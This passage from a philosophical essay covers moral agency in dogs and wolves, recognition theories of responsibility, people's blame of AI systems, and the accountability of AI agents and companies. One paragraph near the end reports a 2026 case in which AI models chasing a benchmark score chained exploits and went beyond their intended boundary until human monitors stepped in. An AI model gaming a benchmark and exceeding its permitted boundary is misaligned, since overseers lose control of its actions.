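| Making friendly contact after a fight | Asking for forgiveness | It may be a way to prevent another attack. |

Resemblance alone doesn't establish the second premise, so Behdadi adds a "function argument". Humans and wolves both live in groups, divide up tasks and share food, so both need ways to stop conflict from ruining cooperation. Human blame and canine play norms serve this function, and Behdadi argues they do so through the same mechanisms. Members of both species recognise norms, come to follow them for their own sake, and communicate when someone breaks one.

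A shared function is some reason to look for shared mechanisms, but not a strong reason to expect them. Ants also cooperate in large groups, presumably without blaming one another. The claim about mechanisms therefore needs evidence from how canids behave.

### What the play studies found

The idea that a bow can be an apology comes largely from Marc Bekoff, who reported in 1995 that canids tend to bow just before or after actions a partner could mistake for aggression, such as biting and shaking the head. But Byosiere, Espinosa and Smuts (2016) found that adult pet dogs mostly bow after a brief pause in play. In *Investigating the Function of Play Bows in Dog and Wolf Puppies*, Byosiere, Espinosa and colleagues (2016) then did the same analysis for puppies, recording what each partner did immediately before and after every bow.

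| | Dog puppies | Wolf puppies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Animals observed | 10 | 15, including some adult partners |
| Bows | 136 | 69 |
| Bows made when the partners could see each other | 135 | 69 |
| Bows made just after the bowing animal had nipped or bitten | 21 (15%) | 13 (19%) |
| Bows made just before or after a bite with a head-shake | 0 | 0 |

The dog puppies' bows usually restarted a paused game, while the wolf puppies' bows didn't seem to. In the one case where the partners couldn't see each other, the dog that bowed also barked, which fits Behdadi's claim that dogs notice whether others are paying attention. But there was no good evidence that bows clarified rough behaviour, except perhaps in a few cases among the wolves.

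This counts against the idea that bows are mainly for apologising, but some could still be apologies. If Jethro bit Zeke and then bowed after both had stood still for two seconds, the researchers would have recorded a bow after a pause. A better test would count how often a bow follows a hard bite, then compare this with how often one follows a pause that happens for another reason, such as a passing car. Bekoff's puppies were also younger (three to seven weeks) than the dogs in the later study (roughly two to eight months).

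The evidence on fairness is also mixed. Some researchers proposed a "50:50 rule", under which play partners take turns at winning and stronger animals hold back. Essler, Cafazzo and colleagues tested this in *Play Behavior in Wolves* (2016) on two groups of six wolf puppies, before and after the puppies joined packs with adults. They counted "winning" actions, such as chasing and play biting, and "losing" ones, such as lying down. They scored each pair from 0 (perfectly equal) to 1 (the same wolf always wins).

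Adult-puppy pairs in the mixed packs scored 0.57 on average, so the adult had the advantage in about 78% of these actions. The adults, who should have been holding back, attacked more and handicapped themselves less than the puppies. Play between puppies was more equal on average, but in some pairs it was completely one-sided.

Dogs don't follow the rule either. *Back to the Future*, a review of wolf and dog behaviour, reports that adult dogs seem to keep their usual rank when they play. Among 49 dogs in a dog park, play was no more equal between friends than between strangers. On her website, the dog behaviourist Patricia McConnell describes a study of puppies in which 12 of the 15 pairs in the first two litters didn't share the roles equally.

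So canids probably don't have a norm of taking turns, but they could still have a norm against hurting each other. A wolf that wins every game might bite gently every time. Essler and colleagues defined a play bite as an inhibited one, so the adults' many bites didn't necessarily break any norm. To test for a norm against hurting, researchers would need to measure how hard the animals bite and observe what happens after a bite that hurts, not just count bites.

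The findings about cheats have a similar problem. Bekoff observed that coyote puppies are less likely to play with individuals that don't play fairly. Essler and colleagues, however, found that unequal pairs of wolves played for just as long as equal ones, and McConnell mentions a puppy who preferred to start games with a sister who always won. But an animal can lose without being cheated. Essler and colleagues also left out pairs that played for less than a minute in total, and in those pairs one wolf might have been avoiding the other.

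The evidence that canids are lenient towards the young is weaker still. Behdadi cites observations that canids forgive young players' mistakes. The adult wolves clearly didn't let the puppies win, but that study didn't measure how adults reacted when a puppy bit too hard, or compare this with their reaction to an adult that did the same.

### Norms or learned habits?

A dog that has chewed up a newspaper may look guilty when its owner comes home. Many scientists explain this by associative learning. On this account, the dog has learned that shouting follows when chewed paper and its owner are both present, and it cowers because it expects the shouting. These scientists often appeal to Morgan's canon, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan's principle that we should not explain an animal's behaviour by a "higher" mental process if a "lower" one can fairly explain it.

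Simoneau-Gilbert (2025) notes in *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?* that some psychologists find the canon's distinction between higher and lower processes unclear. *In praise of animals* argues that choosing the less humanlike explanation is a decision about method rather than a discovery. A determined person can explain any behaviour in unflattering terms, as cynics do when they attribute every kind act to hidden selfishness.

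That warning about single anecdotes like Grace's is fair, but associative learning is a serious explanation of play because it predicts much of what researchers see. If a puppy bites too hard, its partner leaves and the play ends. After enough repetitions, the puppy bites more gently, without needing any idea of a rule.

Behdadi replies that if canids followed the rules only to avoid punishment, strong animals would break them whenever they had nothing to fear. Yet play rarely turns into fighting, even between animals of very different sizes. This answers well the claim that canids follow the rules only because they fear retaliation. It answers less well the claim that they follow them to avoid losing the fun of play, because even the biggest dog loses that fun if other dogs refuse to play with it.

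Learning also isn't the opposite of having norms, since people learn theirs too, sometimes from being told off. What we need to know is whether the dog has learned only that hard bites end games, or something closer to the idea that one doesn't bite hard. Some observations could help:

- **Accidents.** Suppose one dog bites hard on purpose and another bites just as hard because a third dog crashed into it. If only pain matters, the victim should respond to both in the same way. If it is readier to play again with the dog that had an accident, it may be responding to something like ill will.
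- **Cheating someone else.** A dog that avoids a cheat after being bitten has learned from experience. If it objected when the cheat bit another dog, with nothing to gain for itself, that would look more like indignation.
- **Whose fault it was.** If bows are apologies, the dog that bit should bow more often than its victim. If they only restart play, either dog should be equally likely to bow.

No single result would be decisive, since a clever enough animal might also learn by association that accidents don't predict further bites. But if canids passed all three tests with unfamiliar partners, an explanation based on simple associations would become very complicated, and Morgan's canon would support it much less.

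### Feeling another animal's suffering

Simoneau-Gilbert defends animal moral agency without relying on play. Her starting point is emotional contagion, the capacity to catch another's emotion, which she says researchers have observed in all mammals and some birds. She argues that an animal has access to the badness of another's suffering if it meets three conditions:

1. Its empathy is directed at another individual who is suffering.
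2. It suffers in tune with that individual.
3. This experience is unpleasant, and the unpleasantness reveals that the other's suffering is bad.

Simoneau-Gilbert argues that a shared feeling can be enough to give an animal some access to moral facts. The animal doesn't need the concept "bad", a wish to help, or anything that would count as moral knowledge. This is a more surprising claim than Véliz's, which was only that feeling is necessary for understanding harm.

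The first condition is the hardest to establish. When one puppy whines and another becomes upset, the second puppy may just feel bad, without its distress being about the first puppy. A person can similarly pick up a gloomy mood from other people without noticing whose mood it was. In that case, the second puppy would have access only to its own suffering.

Experiments on helping have the same difficulty. In 1964, Stanley Wechkin, Jules Masserman and William Terris gave rhesus monkeys a device that delivered food but also gave another monkey a painful electric shock. Simoneau-Gilbert reports that most of the monkeys held back from using it, and that two refused to eat, one for five days and one for twelve. People took this as evidence of altruism. It is certainly evidence that the other monkey's pain mattered a great deal to them.

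But a monkey might refuse to use the device because it finds another monkey's screams unbearable, without caring about the monkey that is screaming. Researchers could test this by letting it shut out the sight and sound of the other monkey. If it did so and then ate, it would mainly have been protecting itself, but if it still went hungry, that would be much stronger evidence that it cares. A Kantian would remain unconvinced that it is a moral agent, because even a monkey that cares may not be able to ask itself whether it ought to.

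Simoneau-Gilbert thinks this Kantian standard is a mistake. Theories that set a threshold for moral agency have trouble saying at what age a child crosses it. She concludes that moral agency comes in degrees and involves several capacities, and that some animals have it, though to a much lesser degree than most humans. She also separates moral agency from moral responsibility, so her "moral agents" can include animals that Rowlands would call moral subjects. But she goes further than Rowlands and argues that animals hold each other responsible through anger. She also tentatively argues that we may be justified in holding some domesticated animals responsible.

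She discusses an objection to her own view of anger. Zeke may be angry because he predicted a gentle bite and got a hard one, as people get angry with a door that jams. Resentment involves a different kind of expectation, about how others *ought* to behave. The test with accidental bites would help here too, because accidental and deliberate bites would be equally unexpected.

Moral agency plausibly comes in degrees, but dogs and small children don't seem to be close together on a single scale. A three-year-old may be worse than an adult dog at playing without hurting anyone, but he is already learning to ask why a rule exists. Delon points out that children, unlike dogs, will normally become moral agents.

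Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility make it easier to say which kinds dogs might have. Delon is inclined to think that we can judge animals' characters but shouldn't hold them accountable. Grace's patience may reflect well on her even if she never thinks about it, which would be a simple form of attributability. No animal seems fully answerable, because none can consider whether its reasons were good.

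Accountability is the most uncertain. If dogs distinguish ill will from accidents, emotion and a few shared norms might be enough to make Jethro accountable to Zeke, even if neither dog reflects. It wouldn't follow that Jethro is accountable to us. An owner can make him cower by shouting at him for chewing the newspaper, but can't explain to him why chewing it was wrong.

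## Can recognition by others make something a moral agent?

Owners still blame their dogs, and courts once tried pigs. In 1457 a court at Savigny, in Burgundy, tried a sow and her six piglets for killing a five-year-old boy. It had the sow hanged but let the piglets off because, although they had blood on them, nobody could prove that they had joined in. The court treated the animals as moral agents, yet hardly anyone today thinks the sow did wrong.

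Treating something as a moral agent includes blaming it, thanking it and listening to its excuses. Something has the *standing* of a moral agent if others may rightly treat it this way. The word "recognition" blurs this difference because it has two senses. Someone who recognises a friend in a crowd notices something that was already true, while a chair who recognises a speaker at a meeting gives him a right to speak that he didn't have before. It is widely accepted that we can recognise moral agents in the first sense. It is much more controversial that we can do so in the second sense, so that something could gain or lose moral agency because of how others respond to it.

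### Demands and the authority to make them

Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, imagines that someone is standing on your foot. You could get him to move by letting him see that you are in pain, and a whimper might be enough. His reason for moving would then be that pain is bad, which is a reason for anyone who can relieve it. Or you could demand that he get off. His reason would then be that you have the authority to demand this and he has to answer to you if he refuses. Darwall calls this a second-personal reason, because it depends on a relationship between someone who can make a claim and someone who can answer it.

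Someone could follow all the right rules without accepting any reasons of this kind. Darwall describes a person who never treads on anyone's feet, and thinks it supremely important not to, but denies that anybody may hold him to it. A nurse like this would take care to ring every patient on time, but would be baffled if one complained about a missed call. Darwall thinks she couldn't consistently believe that patients had a right to their calls, or even that she was morally obliged to make them, because on his view a moral obligation is something that others have the authority to demand.

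An AI agent could easily be like this nurse. If developers train it never to miss a call, it may follow the norm perfectly without any idea that the woman in particular has a claim on it. One test is whom it allows to release it from the promise. It needn't ring if the woman tells it not to bother, but it should still ring her if only the patient in the next bed says so.

Darwall defines authority, accountability, valid claims and second-personal reasons in terms of one another. He argues that, as a result, facts about what would be good or useful can't by themselves establish that someone is accountable. Suppose that blaming the hospital's agent comforted patients and made the agent more reliable. Those would be good reasons to act as if we blamed it, but they wouldn't show that it was accountable to anyone.

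To be held responsible, an agent would need what Darwall calls second-personal competence, the ability to accept a demand as legitimate and hold oneself to it. It makes sense to hold someone responsible only on grounds she could appreciate if you pointed them out. Giving advice doesn't assume this ability. You can tell someone she ought to take her pills, and add "trust me", without supposing she can see why.

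Even a sergeant who orders a private to do ten push-ups assumes that he has this competence. She may warn him that she will put him in detention, but she takes her warning to be different from the same threat made by someone with no right to punish him. If she blames him for disobeying, she assumes he could see for himself that he was to blame. So although only she can give the orders, Darwall thinks she must credit him with an authority they share, which includes the authority to hold himself to account.

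This makes Darwall less of a recognition theorist than he may seem. He argues that anyone who makes a demand is committed to thinking that the other person can answer it, but that assumption can be false. The sergeant's respect doesn't give the private his competence, and she could be wrong about him. If she shouted the same order at a dog and blamed it for disobeying, she would be making the same assumption, and it would be false. Darwall himself distinguishes authority that people merely treat as genuine from authority that is genuine.

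### Keeping score

The philosopher Robert Brandom gives other people a larger role. On his account, to assert something is to take on a commitment, and listeners "keep score" by tracking what each speaker is committed to and entitled to say. If someone tells the woman, "I'll ring with your results before Thursday's operation," she can treat the speaker as committed to ringing by Thursday, and therefore to having the results by then. If she knows that the laboratory is closed until Friday, she can conclude that the speaker wasn't entitled to say this. The speaker keeps score on her too. If she says that she will be at home all Wednesday, she can't reasonably complain about a call that afternoon. On this view, a commitment exists because people attribute commitments to one another and hold one another to them, not because of something hidden in the speaker's head.

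In *Asymmetric Communication*, Enzo Fenoglio applies this to language models and concludes that people keep score on the models, which keep no score themselves. He says that three conditions hold whenever a person and a model communicate:

- Only the person enforces standards of correctness.
- Only people bear commitments and accountability.
- What the model produces has standing only if people take it up.

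He thinks these conditions hold however capable the model is, and that better models only make them easier to forget.

The condition about uptake applies equally to machines and people. If a nurse thinks a woman is behind a curtain and promises her a call, but the bed is empty, the nurse hasn't given her anything to rely on.

The condition about correctness is doubtful as a description of AI agents at work, because they can do what looks very much like keeping score. If the woman says her operation is on Friday, the hospital's agent can tell her that her records list it for Thursday, and she can check her letter and find that the agent is right. The agent can also list what staff have promised to do, remind a surgeon that he said he would sign a form by noon, and cross this off when he explains that the patient has changed her mind.

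AI agents also check one another's work, sometimes with nobody watching. Fenoglio replies that such exchanges mean something only because a person will interpret them at some stage. But suppose two hospitals' agents agree to swap appointments, and one of them doesn't make the swap. Staff who open the log a month later will want to know which agent agreed to do what. They will think they are finding out about an agreement, not creating one by reading about it. (He could say that the agreement was really between the hospitals. That may be true, but it concerns whom the agreement binds, not when it was made.)

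Fenoglio would also say that a model's record of commitments is only a cause of its outputs. To undertake commitments of its own, the model would have to be in a position where others can challenge it, sanction it and withdraw its entitlements, and where it bears the consequences. He thinks no behaviour could show that a model meets this requirement, because it concerns the model's position rather than its abilities. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system such a position.

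Hospitals could already provide much of this. Staff can challenge the agent's list, and if it breaks several promises, they can withdraw its entitlement to make more. The remaining question is whether the agent *bears* the consequences. It does if that means only that its position changes. But if the agent has to mind the consequences, the requirement isn't purely about position, because only some things are able to mind.

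Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that something can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents it deals with can sanction it. The outputs of a model trained only to predict text don't have that function. Further training for accuracy may change that, but on their view nobody would be able to sanction the model even then. They also discuss how people can use an AI system to make assertions of their own. If a hospital's AI agent promises a patient a call, the promise might likewise be the hospital's, made through the agent, and many patients would probably take it that way.

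Leighton's conclusion in *Do LLMs Speak?* (2025) sounds like Fenoglio's. Leighton distinguishes norm-sensitivity, the capacity to track and adapt to the norms of language, from norm-responsibility, the capacity to own one's commitments and be accountable for them. On Leighton's account, language models have plenty of norm-sensitivity but no norm-responsibility. If norm-responsibility is a capacity, we can test for it, for example by checking whether an agent that discovers an old broken promise does something about it without anyone complaining. On Fenoglio's view, no result of such a test could count as evidence.

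### Going by appearances

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, thinks we should stop asking what robots are like inside, because we manage without knowing this about people. A court can't inspect a defendant's will to find out whether it was free, so it reconstructs the crime from the available evidence and tries to imagine how the defendant and the victim saw the situation. Coeckelbergh argues that we ascribe agency to people according to how they appear to us, and that we may do the same with a machine to the extent that it appears like us. He calls this virtual agency, and says that virtual responsibility comes with it.

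Coeckelbergh doesn't think that just any impression is enough, since some reconstructions of a crime are better than others. Neither pets nor the robots of the time seemed like moral agents to him or to most people, so he said we should blame a robot's users and designers. He also thinks virtual responsibility justifies, at most, virtual blame and punishment, which require only the *appearance* of suffering. For example, a robot could look unhappy when someone told it off. But he suspects that punishing machines this way would tend to dehumanise society.

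A language-model agent that gives reasons and apologises comes much closer to meeting his standard than the robots of 2009 did. But its designers can choose how it appears. The hospital could give the agent a name and a warm voice, or have the same program send unsigned text messages. If both versions broke a promise because of the same fault, patients would be much more likely to see the one with the voice as responsible. The hospital could therefore shift blame onto the software by making it sound more apologetic.

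Coeckelbergh could reply that people would see through this once they knew the system better. That is probably true, but it suggests that they were trying to find out what the system is like, and that their first impression was wrong. Similarly, judges have only the evidence to go on, but we think something has gone terribly wrong if they send an innocent person to prison. Coeckelbergh's advice to be very careful before judging *people* makes most sense if there is a fact about them that we could get wrong.

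### Standing denied and standing imposed

Suppose the hospital secretly replaces its agent with a human worker and tells patients that she is the software. They think there is nobody to argue with, so they never do, and the hospital answers for everything she says. If she can't be bothered to look up a man's results and tells him they are clear, she wrongs him, even though no patient recognises her as someone who could wrong them. Fenoglio might say that she has standing because she takes part in human practices elsewhere in her life, but this reply is weaker for people who have had very little recognition anywhere.

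In the American South before the Civil War, the law treated enslaved people as property. They generally couldn't make binding contracts or testify against white people. Enslaved people were still moral agents. They made promises to one another, protected or betrayed one another, and could be right or wrong to do so. If moral agency depended on recognition from people with the power to refuse it, slaveholders could have deprived the people they enslaved of moral agency just by refusing to recognize it.

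Slaveholders refused only part of that recognition. In a speech in 1852, Frederick Douglass pointed out that Virginia would execute a black man for any of 72 crimes, but a white man for only two of them. He argued that this was an admission that the slave was "a moral, intellectual, and responsible being". The law held enslaved people to account while denying them the authority to hold others to account. On Darwall's analysis this is incoherent, because anyone who blames a person already credits them with that authority, which everyone shares.

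Other kinds of recognition may commit people to less. The philosopher Robert Stern argues that someone can have recognition in Hegel's sense without having second-personal authority. He defends this with Hegel's discussion of master and slave, in which the master wants the slave to acknowledge him but need not accept that the slave may demand anything in return.

Enslaved people recognised one another, and this mattered enormously to them. A recognition theorist might argue that this recognition made them moral agents. But a man sold to a farm where nobody spoke his language and everyone treated him as livestock would still have been a moral agent when he arrived.

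Animal trials show the opposite mistake, which is treating something as a moral agent when it isn't one. According to a famous and perhaps embellished story, the lawyer Bartholomew Chassenée defended some rats in the early sixteenth century that had eaten the barley around Autun. When they didn't appear in court, he argued that the local cats had made the journey too dangerous. The rats had no part in this argument. The court had the power to treat them as defendants, but it couldn't make them capable of doing wrong.

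The sow at Savigny wouldn't have been a murderer even if every judge in France had thought she was, so the argument doesn't depend on whether the courts believed that the animals were guilty. Perhaps they didn't, and meant the trials as rituals to restore order after a shocking event.

The table tests five versions of the recognition view against these cases.

| Version | Enslaved people | Animals on trial | Does it survive? |
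| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anything that people treat as a moral agent is one. | Makes their agency depend on how others happened to treat them | Wrongly includes the sow | No |
| Nothing is a moral agent unless people actually treat it as one. | Wrongly excludes the man whom everyone treats as livestock | Allows us to exclude the sow | No |
| Moral agents are those who actually recognise one another. | Includes people who had a community, but not the isolated man | Excludes the sow, who recognised nobody | No |
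| A moral agent is whatever others *ought* to recognise as one. | Includes them all | Excludes the sow | Yes, if we can say why they ought to |
| Recognition gives moral agents particular duties and powers. | Compatible with their agency | Compatible with the sow's lack of it | Yes, but it doesn't say who is a moral agent |

Brandom's account is close to the version about mutual recognition, which gives the right answer about the sow because she couldn't recognise others in return. If we say that the isolated man counts as a moral agent because he *could* recognise others and answer their claims, we have moved to the version about what people ought to recognise. They ought to recognise him because of his competence, which he has whether or not they notice it.

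The version about duties and powers claims less, but it often matters. A nurse acquires her duties when a ward appoints her, and a promise usually binds only if the other person accepts it. If nobody at the hospital treats the AI agent's words as the agent's own promise, it may not owe the woman a call, even if it is the kind of thing that could owe her one.

### Whom people actually blame

Coeckelbergh is right that appearances affect how people treat machines. In their review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Freire, Nahon and colleagues attribute much of this to language. We normally hear fluent conversation only from people, so we perceive a mind behind it, a little like seeing faces in clouds, and knowing we are talking to software may not stop us. They also describe research suggesting that people judge minds on two dimensions, "agency", which includes planning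 and self-control, and "experience", which includes pain and pleasure. Someone could therefore think the hospital's agent planned badly without thinking it felt anything.

The psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz proposed in 2015 that people expect five things of a morally competent partner:

- a system of norms, which it applies differently in different contexts and updates as it learns;
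- a moral vocabulary;
- moral judgement, along with appropriate feeling;
- the ability to make decisions in the light of its norms;
- moral communication, such as criticising others, making excuses and apologising.

They predicted that people would treat a robot as a moral agent, and blame it, if they thought it had the norms and at least one of the other four. This account describes what people expect and doesn't try to define "true" moral competence.

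Malle and Scheutz give the example of Sharon, who takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying. About three-quarters of people think she did this intentionally. They should become surer if they hear that she was homeless and needed a shirt, and change their minds if they hear that she forgot to take it off in the fitting room. A robot that blamed her equally in both cases wouldn't seem competent. Malle and Scheutz doubt that judging her correctly requires any emotion, but they suggest that a robot may need to *express* some. People might be disturbed if a robot calmly said that a man deserved considerable blame for hitting a child.

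Language models now seem to have most of these abilities, at least in conversation. But experiments on blame suggest that people's reactions are more mixed than a simple threshold would predict. In 2012, Peter Kahn and colleagues had 40 students play a game with a humanoid robot called Robovie, which wrongly told them they hadn't won a $20 prize. In interviews afterwards, 65% held Robovie at least partly accountable. On average, they considered it less accountable than a person but more so than a vending machine.

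People may also hold machines to different norms. In two online experiments with 316 participants, published in 2015, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues described a human or a robot who could sacrifice one person to save several. Participants expected the sacrifice more from the robot than from the human, and blamed the robot more if it didn't make it.

In two 2021 studies with more than 3,500 participants, Gabriel Lima and colleagues found that people wanted to punish automated agents that had caused harm. Yet participants didn't think the agents had mental states, and they doubted that the punishment would deter anything or give anyone what they deserved. This is awkward for the view that recognition confers standing as a moral agent, because participants treated the machines as fit for punishment while denying that they had the mental states that would make them so.

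In 2024, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues ran a modified "moral Turing test". A representative sample of 299 American adults read moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4, without knowing which were which. They rated GPT-4's higher on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness. When asked which ones a computer had written, they did better than chance, possibly because GPT-4's seemed too good to have been written by a person.

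In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated ethical advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column. GPT-4o is old now, and newer models might well do better. But people can respect advice without recognizing its source as a moral agent. For example, readers can find a book of ethics wise and trustworthy without thinking that the book could wrong them.

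Minjoo Joo's three studies, published in December 2024, are more relevant to blame. People who saw a more humanlike mind in an AI system were more likely to blame it for a moral transgression, and the effect also appeared when Joo varied how humanlike the AI's mind seemed. So people's blame seems to depend partly on what they think the AI's mind is like. They may often be wrong about that, but they usually aren't granting the AI a status, as a chair does when giving someone the floor. Joo also warns that companies could use AI as a scapegoat.

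### When an office blames its software

Scapegoating is especially dangerous in public administration. Suppose a public hospital's software wrongly removes a patient from a waiting list. The clerk says the system decided, the manager says the clerk approved it, and the supplier says the hospital chose the settings. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, call an arrangement like this an "ethics sink" because responsibility disappears in it.

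They argue that a democratic bureaucracy is legitimate partly because its officials answer to one another and ultimately to elected politicians. Officials give up some freedom to act on their own convictions, and in exchange they take little blame for decisions that follow the rules. This works only if someone else in the chain of accountability answers for those decisions, and if officials care about penalties and promotions. An office that treats its software as another official adds a member to that chain with no job or career to lose.

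Schmitz and Bryson deny that AI has to have this effect. They blame the design of the technology and of the institution that uses it, and they warn that pessimism can be self-fulfilling. An office that believes AI is bound to be unaccountable may buy a system that doesn't keep the records it would need to hold anyone to account. They propose three requirements:

- Keep clear and just lines of human accountability.
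- Make sure that the people who work with a system can verify that it is functioning correctly.
- Use AI only where it doesn't weaken the office's legitimacy or its stewardship, meaning its work in keeping government and public life stable over the long term.

The verification requirement keeps the accountability requirement from becoming a formality. If the clerk has thirty seconds to approve each change to the waiting list and can't see the reasons for it, naming her as responsible gives patients someone to blame but doesn't make the list more accurate.

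The stewardship requirement raises a different problem, which would remain even if the software were a moral agent. Officials have different moral outlooks, so a bad instruction is likely to reach someone who questions it or blows the whistle. If one system replaces hundreds of officials, it applies the same outlook to every case. Even a good outlook has blind spots, and there may be nobody left to notice them.

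Fenoglio discusses a case from July 2026 in which AI models pursuing a benchmark score chained together unforeseen exploits and went beyond their intended boundary before human monitors stepped in. He says that software can go beyond human control without taking over human accountability, since people set its objective, permissions and boundary. He is right that those people are still accountable, but this doesn't show that a machine could never be responsible as well.

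An ethics sink appears when people treat blame as a fixed quantity, so that they blame the staff less if they blame the software more. Even if the hospital came to believe the software had wronged the woman, it would still owe her its own apology and the name of a person who will find out why nobody rang.

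## Can a company or an AI system be held to account?

After the hospital apologizes, the woman can ask for the records, complain to a regulator and, if the missed call cost her money, sue. The company will still exist next month to answer her, but it is less clear that the software will, or that anything she or a court did to the software would matter to it.

Blame can be fitting even when nobody can act on it. We can blame a nurse who died the day after she broke a promise, though we can't ask her why she did it. Holding someone to account is a more practical business, and the target needs four features:

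- **It persists.** Whatever answers for the missed call has to be the thing that missed it.
- **It can explain itself.** It can say why it didn't ring, and its answer has something to do with the real reason.
- **It can make amends.** It can put things right, or compensate the woman for what it can't put right.
- **A sanction can affect it.** Someone can respond to the wrong in a way that costs it something.

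| Requirement | Hospital company | Language-model agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persists | Yes, through changes of staff and owners, unless somebody winds it up | Depends on whether "it" means the model, one running copy or the whole installation |
| Explains itself | Yes, through its staff and records, though its lawyers may advise against it | Fluently, but the explanation may not match what caused the omission |
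| Makes amends | Can apologise, pay and change its procedures | Can apologise and ring now, but owns nothing to pay with |
| Sanction affects it | A fine or a lost licence sets back its aims | Staff can restrict, retrain or delete it, but it is disputed whether any of these is a sanction |

### Which agent broke the promise?

Persistence is a bigger problem for the agent than it may seem. Suppose the hospital runs forty copies of one model. On Monday, one copy promises the woman a call and records the promise. That copy shuts down when the conversation ends. Somebody clears the agent's memory on Tuesday, and the supplier replaces the model with a newer version on Wednesday, before the woman complains on Thursday.

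- **Copies.** The other thirty-nine copies promised nothing. But if the fault was in how the model ranks its tasks, they all share it, so it makes sense to correct all of them for what one did. Nobody would treat a careless nurse's identical twin that way.
- **Resets.** An agent with no memory of Monday can read the transcript and accept that it made the promise, much as a man might accept his friends' account of what he did when he was drunk. It can still apologise and ring, but it knows no more than the woman does about why it didn't ring before.
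- **Replaced versions.** The new model is like a nurse who takes over a colleague's patients. She ought to make the calls her colleague promised. If it is already too late, she can apologise on the ward's behalf, but she hasn't done anything wrong herself.

Companies survive much bigger changes. A hospital may replace all its staff over thirty years and still owe the pensions it promised at the start. Its contracts, accounts and job titles carry over, and the law determines which company is which. By analogy, the best target for a complaint about the agent may be the whole installation, including its role, instructions, permissions, memory and records. The installation would remain the same when its models were replaced, as a company does when its staff change.

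The drawback is that the operator decides where an installation begins and ends. If the hospital could delete "Ward Assistant" after a scandal and start "Care Assistant" with the same model and a clean record, no installation would be left to hold to account for the scandal. Company owners have tried something similar by moving assets to a new firm and leaving the debts with the old one. Accountable agents would need rules against this too.

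### A view that no member holds

A company could have all four features and its name could still be only shorthand for the people in it. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List points out that economists and political scientists can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents with goals, which gives us provisional grounds for thinking that they are agents. The pedestrians on a street are not a group agent, and neither are workers on strike, although they act together.

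Being an agent isn't enough for responsibility. List adapts three further conditions from his 2011 book with Pettit:

- **Moral agency:** the group can judge its options as right or wrong and respond appropriately to those judgements. (This is narrower than the usual meaning of "moral agency".)
- **Knowledge:** it has the information it needs to make those judgements, or reasonable access to it.
- **Control:** it has the control it needs to choose between its options.

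A well-organised hospital can meet these conditions through its ethics committee, its complaints office and its board. Pettit calls such a group "conversable", because we can challenge its actions with reasons and ask for reasons in return.

List and Pettit use results about voting to answer the objection that the judgements are really the directors'. Suppose the hospital's rule is to compensate a patient for a missed call if and only if staff promised the call, the patient relied on it and the hospital had no excuse. Three directors consider the woman's case.

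| | Did staff promise? | Did she rely on it? | Was there no excuse? | Should we compensate her? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chair | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Medical director | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Finance director | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 3–0 |

Each director is consistent, since each thinks that one condition fails and so votes against compensation. But the board has decided that all three conditions hold and that it owes her nothing, which contradicts its own rule.

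The board can fix this in two ways. It can vote on the three conditions and apply the rule to the results. The hospital will then conclude that it owes her compensation, although every director thinks it doesn't. Or the board can vote only on compensation and refuse, but then it can't tell her why, because two of its three directors would reject any reason it gave.

List concludes that a group often can't be rational if its view on each question has to follow its members' views on that question. The members' views and the procedure together still determine the group's view, but not question by question. He adds that it may then be unfair to hold individual members responsible for what the group does.

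This is a good argument that the hospital's view can differ from every director's, but a weaker argument that the hospital has a mind. A spreadsheet that applied the rule to the three ballots would also produce a conclusion that no director accepts, and we wouldn't blame the spreadsheet. The directors could also change the procedure after seeing the result.

List thinks individuals can still be responsible for a group's action if they knowingly carried it out, authorised it or designed the organisation that produced it, but their shares may not add up to full responsibility for it. In 1987 a ferry, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, sank in the English Channel and killed almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, yet the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the disaster. In an earlier chapter, *Group Responsibility*,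 List (2019) takes his view to support civil and even criminal liability for companies themselves.

He also warns against concluding that something is responsible just because we need a culprit. A hurricane isn't responsible for the terrible damage it can do, even when hardly any human is responsible either. So the case for blaming the ferry company depends on whether it met the three conditions.

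### Can a company have something like guilt?

Philosophers influenced by Strawson often think a full moral agent must be capable of guilt and indignation as well as good judgement. In *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, Björnsson and Hess (2017) argue that some companies can meet even this condition. They work out which features of guilt matter for moral agency, then look for those features in a company.

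Their example is Acme, an imaginary chemicals manufacturer that is committed to making a profit and, less firmly, to protecting the environment. A competitor accuses it of polluting a river, and there is a public outcry. Acme then goes through something like the stages of guilt:

1. It investigates, and the board votes that Acme is responsible. This is its equivalent of believing that it is to blame.
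2. It reprimands the managers behind the new production line and hires a consultant to find out what went wrong. This is its anger at itself.
3. It becomes almost too cooperative about other environmental issues, donates to causes connected with the river and starts assessing the damage so that it can clean it up. This is its penance.
4. Employees become more careful, often without deciding to, and their colleagues encourage them until careful work is normal. Acme has changed its ways.

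Björnsson and Hess point out that all the official steps could happen even if every employee privately thought the accusation was false. The employees would be acting on Acme's position, just as they acted on its earlier position that the new product would sell.

Someone might object that this isn't guilt because it doesn't hurt. Björnsson and Hess reply that when a company changes its values, it comes into conflict with its own habits and earlier commitments, and it has reason to avoid that disruption. They think the disruption can satisfy indignant people as well as pain can, but this seems doubtful. Moving to a new computer system might disrupt the hospital just as badly, and the woman would get no satisfaction from that. She would want the disruption to come from the hospital's recognition of what it did to her, so the recognition matters more than the disruption.

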